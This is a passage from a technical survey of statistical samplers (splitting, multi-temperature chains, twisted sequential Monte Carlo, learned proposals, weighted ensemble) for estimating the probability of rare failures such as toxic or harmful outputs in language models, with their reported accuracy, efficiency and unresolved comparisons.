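Each stage has 1,000 prompts, and the 100 with the longest answers seed the next one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the levels were 878, 1,719, 8,118 and 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability was 3.35 × 10⁻⁴ from 3,700 answers. Naive sampling with that many answers would produce about one hit on average. If the draws within each stage were independent, the relative error would be about 17%, and naive sampling would need about 100,000 answers to match it. The actual gain is smaller because the draws are correlated.

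To check accuracy, Eshra and colleagues ran the sampler five times in each of four settings, and the average estimates agreed with direct sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these checks covered. None of their reported estimates is below 10⁻⁴, and in 16 of the 40 tests on open-weight models the event was so common that 200 random prompts were enough. The results show that splitting can handle events defined on long answers, but they don't show that it works at the probabilities in Wu and Hilton's benchmark.

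The estimates also depend strongly on the helper model. The probability that Nemotron Nano 9B gives a 20,000-token answer is 0.545 when the prompts come from its own embeddings and 0.0093 when they come from Qwen3-0.6B's. Both figures may be correct, since each helper model defines a different input distribution. A smaller problem is that several prompts can produce equally long answers, and these ties bias the estimated share of prompts that pass a level.

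### Chains at several temperatures

In *Rare event analysis of large language models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) keep the exponential tilt but apply it at several strengths. The prompt is fixed and the generated text is random. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as running Markov chains over complete texts, with a different tilt for each set of chains, and then combining all the samples with the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio, a technique from statistical physics.

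In the notation used for MHIS, let n_k be the number of samples from the run at temperature T_k and Z_k the normalising constant of that run's distribution. Every sample x, whichever run produced it, gets the weight

W(x) = 1 / Σ_k ( n_k · exp(s(x)/T_k) / Z_k )

This is the weight for a mixture of all the tilted distributions. Such a mixture requires every Z_k, which was the obstacle to using one with MHIS. The Bennett ratio finds them all together by solving

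Z_k = Σ_j exp(s(x_j)/T_k) · W(x_j) for every k

where the sum covers the samples from all runs. The condition that the weights sum to 1 fixes the overall scale. The estimate of μ is then the total weight of the hits.

In the two-level example, most runs that sample only at T = 0.67 contain only failures and estimate μ as 1. If the 65,536 draws are instead divided equally among the temperatures 5, 2.24, 1.24 and 0.67, the draws at 1.24 include about 8,200 failures and as many ordinary inputs, which alone gives a relative error of about 1.6%. The tester doesn't need to know in advance which temperature will work, as long as the distributions at neighbouring temperatures overlap.

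These figures assume independent draws, and the Bennett ratio cannot account for failures that no chain has reached. Yang and colleagues compared the method with their own on events whose probabilities they had verified. The method's chains found no examples of events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the chains' small local changes to the text, which make isolated groups of failures hard to find. They also point out that Dorman and colleagues used naive sampling for their reference values, so their results for the rarest events remain unverified.

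### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

A language model generates text from left to right, so a sampler can intervene before the text is complete. Sequential Monte Carlo extends a population of unfinished texts and from time to time copies the promising ones and drops the others. The sampler must estimate how promising an unfinished text is, because the event may depend on words that come much later.

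Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, use a learned function for this, called a twist. After t tokens, the population should follow

π_t(first t tokens) ∝ p(first t tokens) · ψ_t(first t tokens)

where p is here the probability that the model writes those tokens. The best choice for ψ_t is the probability that the model, continuing from these tokens in its usual way, will produce the event. The unfinished texts are then distributed exactly like the beginnings of texts that end in the event, which is what Zhao and colleagues aim for.

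This ideal twist is as hard to compute as μ. Yang and colleagues observe that it equals μ before the first token, and that computing it exactly would mean summing over every possible continuation. For ten GPT-2 tokens, that is about 10⁴⁷ continuations. A neural network can learn an approximation, but training it requires examples of the event, and finding those is itself a rare-event problem. Later versions of the method include a "self-distilled" one from 2025, for text that must satisfy constraints, and one from 2026 that adds adaptive levels.

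### Altered models as proposals

A language model can also serve as a flexible proposal. The prompt is fixed, and only the generated text is random. The tester alters a copy of the original model to make the event more likely, samples texts from the copy, and corrects for the change with importance weights. Both models provide exact next-token probabilities, so the weights involve no unknown normalising constant. Each token can also depend on all the earlier ones, unlike in ITGIS, which samples each position independently.

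Angell and colleagues build their proposal this way, using examples of the event. They report that it needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than naive sampling for harmful outputs with probabilities around 10⁻⁴. Naive sampling needs a million samples to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁴ with a relative error of 10%, so their proposal would need between 50,000 and 100,000.

Yang and colleagues train the weights of a copy of the model to produce the event more often, without using any examples of the event. The training objective rewards a high surrogate score, which is smooth and tends to rise with the event's probability, and subtracts a penalty for departing from the original model. The sampler adjusts the penalty's strength according to the effective sample size.

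The surrogate doesn't have to match the event exactly. If it is also high on non-failures, the sampler wastes some draws on them. But if it is low on one kind of failure, the proposal may hardly ever produce that kind, and the penalty can't correct this.

Choosing the penalty raises a similar problem. The variance depends on the chi-squared divergence from the ideal proposal, but a batch of samples usually misses the texts that contribute most to that divergence. Yang and colleagues therefore start from the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which they can estimate well from a typical batch. This penalty discourages the proposal from concentrating on a few easily found failures, but they acknowledge that it cannot guarantee the proposal covers failures absent from the samples.

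The researchers tested the method on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, using GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. For events defined by the presence of certain tokens, with probabilities from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as naive sampling, including training. On GPT-2, estimates from 128 samples for events below 10⁻⁷ had an average 95th-percentile error of 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. At very low probabilities, this evidence is much stronger than that for the other samplers for generated text, but it comes from researchers testing their own method.

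### Weighted ensemble

Liu and colleagues use weighted ensemble, a method from molecular simulation, to reallocate samples among unfinished texts while leaving the model unchanged. The prompt is fixed and the generated text is random.

The sampler keeps N unfinished texts, each with a starting weight of 1/N. At regular checkpoints it sorts them into bins by a progress measure that should indicate how likely each text is to end in the event. It then gives every occupied bin about the same number of texts and divides the bin's total weight equally among them. For example, if 98 of 100 texts are in an ordinary bin and 2 are in a promising one at the first checkpoint, each bin ends up with 50 texts, and each text has a weight of 0.0196 in the ordinary bin or 0.0004 in the promising one. The estimate of μ is the total weight of the finished texts that show the event, and it is unbiased however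 the bins are chosen.

The bins do affect the variance. With many samples, each checkpoint contributes approximately

(1/N) · Σ_b (π_b²/α_b) · (U_b + V_b)

Here π_b is the probability that the original model's text falls in bin b, and α_b is the share of samples in that bin. V_b measures how much the texts in the bin differ in their chance of ending in the event, and U_b measures how much that chance will change by the next checkpoint. A good progress measure groups texts with similar chances, which makes V_b small.

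Liu and colleagues tested several measures on a small story-writing model. The event was a toxic story, with a probability of about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ for the prompt in the table, and each run used 14,336 samples. The most successful measures grouped texts by the model's internal activations early on and switched to a toxicity score later. The table also includes the learned proposals they tested with the same number of samples. The last column gives the variance of naive sampling divided by that of each method, so a value below 1 means the method did worse than naive sampling.

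| Method | Standard deviation of one estimate | Gain over naive sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Naive sampling (calculated) | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| Weighted ensemble, average layer-4 activations, then score | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.16 |
| Weighted ensemble, last token's layer-3 activations, then score | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.01 |
| Weighted ensemble, toxicity score only | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.38 |
| Weighted ensemble, random bins | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.18 |
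| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.47 |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.63 |

Liu and colleagues report the gains for weighted ensemble but not for the two learned proposals, so those are calculated here with the same formula. The variance of weighted ensemble is twelve times higher with the worst measure than with the best. Even with the best measure, a single run has a relative error of about 160%, but only 2.9% of runs return 0, compared with 84% expected for naive sampling.

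The paper emphasises the error of the average over 40 runs, which is much smaller, between 1% and 4% for the best measures. An average with this much variation would typically be off by about a quarter of the true value, so an error of 1% is partly luck. The reference value is also based on only 13 hits. The small errors are therefore weak evidence that one measure or method is better than another.

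The two learned proposals were less efficient than naive sampling in this test, although Angell and colleagues report a 10- to 20-fold gain in theirs. The tasks and models differ, and a learned proposal's efficiency may depend heavily on how well the tester trains it. Resolving the conflict would require running both methods on the same events with independently tuned implementations.

Liu and colleagues also tested larger models on harmful requests, but the events in their highlighted results were not very rare, with probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%. For disinformation with Llama-3.1-8B, the probability was 2.6%. With 1,024 samples, the best version of weighted ensemble had a standard deviation of 0.52 percentage points, while naive sampling would have about 0.50. For illegal goods, which had a probability of 0.25%, weighted ensemble seemed clearly better, with a standard deviation of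 0.07 percentage points against 0.16 for naive sampling, but these figures come from only five runs.

Weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes after sampling. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the failure probability for one prompt from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, and reused the old samples. The estimates from the two learned proposals were about 60% too low, while those from weighted ensemble with activation-based bins were off by about 2% or less. The learned proposals had concentrated on the original event and rarely produced the texts that the lower threshold added.

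### Remaining weaknesses and missing comparisons

Splitting and chains at several temperatures don't require finding one temperature in advance. Splitting, weighted ensemble and altered models also avoid the harmonic-mean estimate that can ruin MHIS. All the methods except GA-AMLS can represent interactions between tokens, because they keep whole texts together or let each token depend on the earlier ones. GA-AMLS works with activations instead of tokens, but its default prior assumes that the activation coordinates are independent.

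None of these samplers reliably finds a separate cause of failure. In the two-cause example, inputs with four triggers make up about 7% of the inputs that score at least as high as those with 11 helpful tokens. Splitting with single-token moves would still usually miss the four-trigger inputs, because the current level rejects most inputs with only three triggers.

Comparisons at equal compute are also missing. The samplers for generated text have not been compared with ITGIS and MHIS, which solve a different problem. Parulekar and Liu compared GA-AMLS with both, but did not give the methods equal compute. On the 2-layer model, one GA-AMLS estimate took 408 seconds, nearly six times as long as ITGIS and three times as long as MHIS, and used about 40 times as many arithmetic operations as MHIS. Nobody has reported how ITGIS and MHIS perform with that much compute.

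Naive sampling would compare well with GA-AMLS at this compute budget because it can use the same draws for all 256 targets. On the 2-layer model, the arithmetic operations that GA-AMLS uses for 256 estimates would be enough for about 1.9 billion naive draws, nearly half the number used to compute the benchmark's reference values. Naive sampling would get fewer draws at equal running time, since GA-AMLS performs its operations faster. If forward passes take a third of ITGIS's time, naive sampling would get about 290 million draws, enough to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁷ to within about 19%. For a single target, the running time of one estimate would allow only about 1.1 million draws, which would usually contain no hits at 10⁻⁷.
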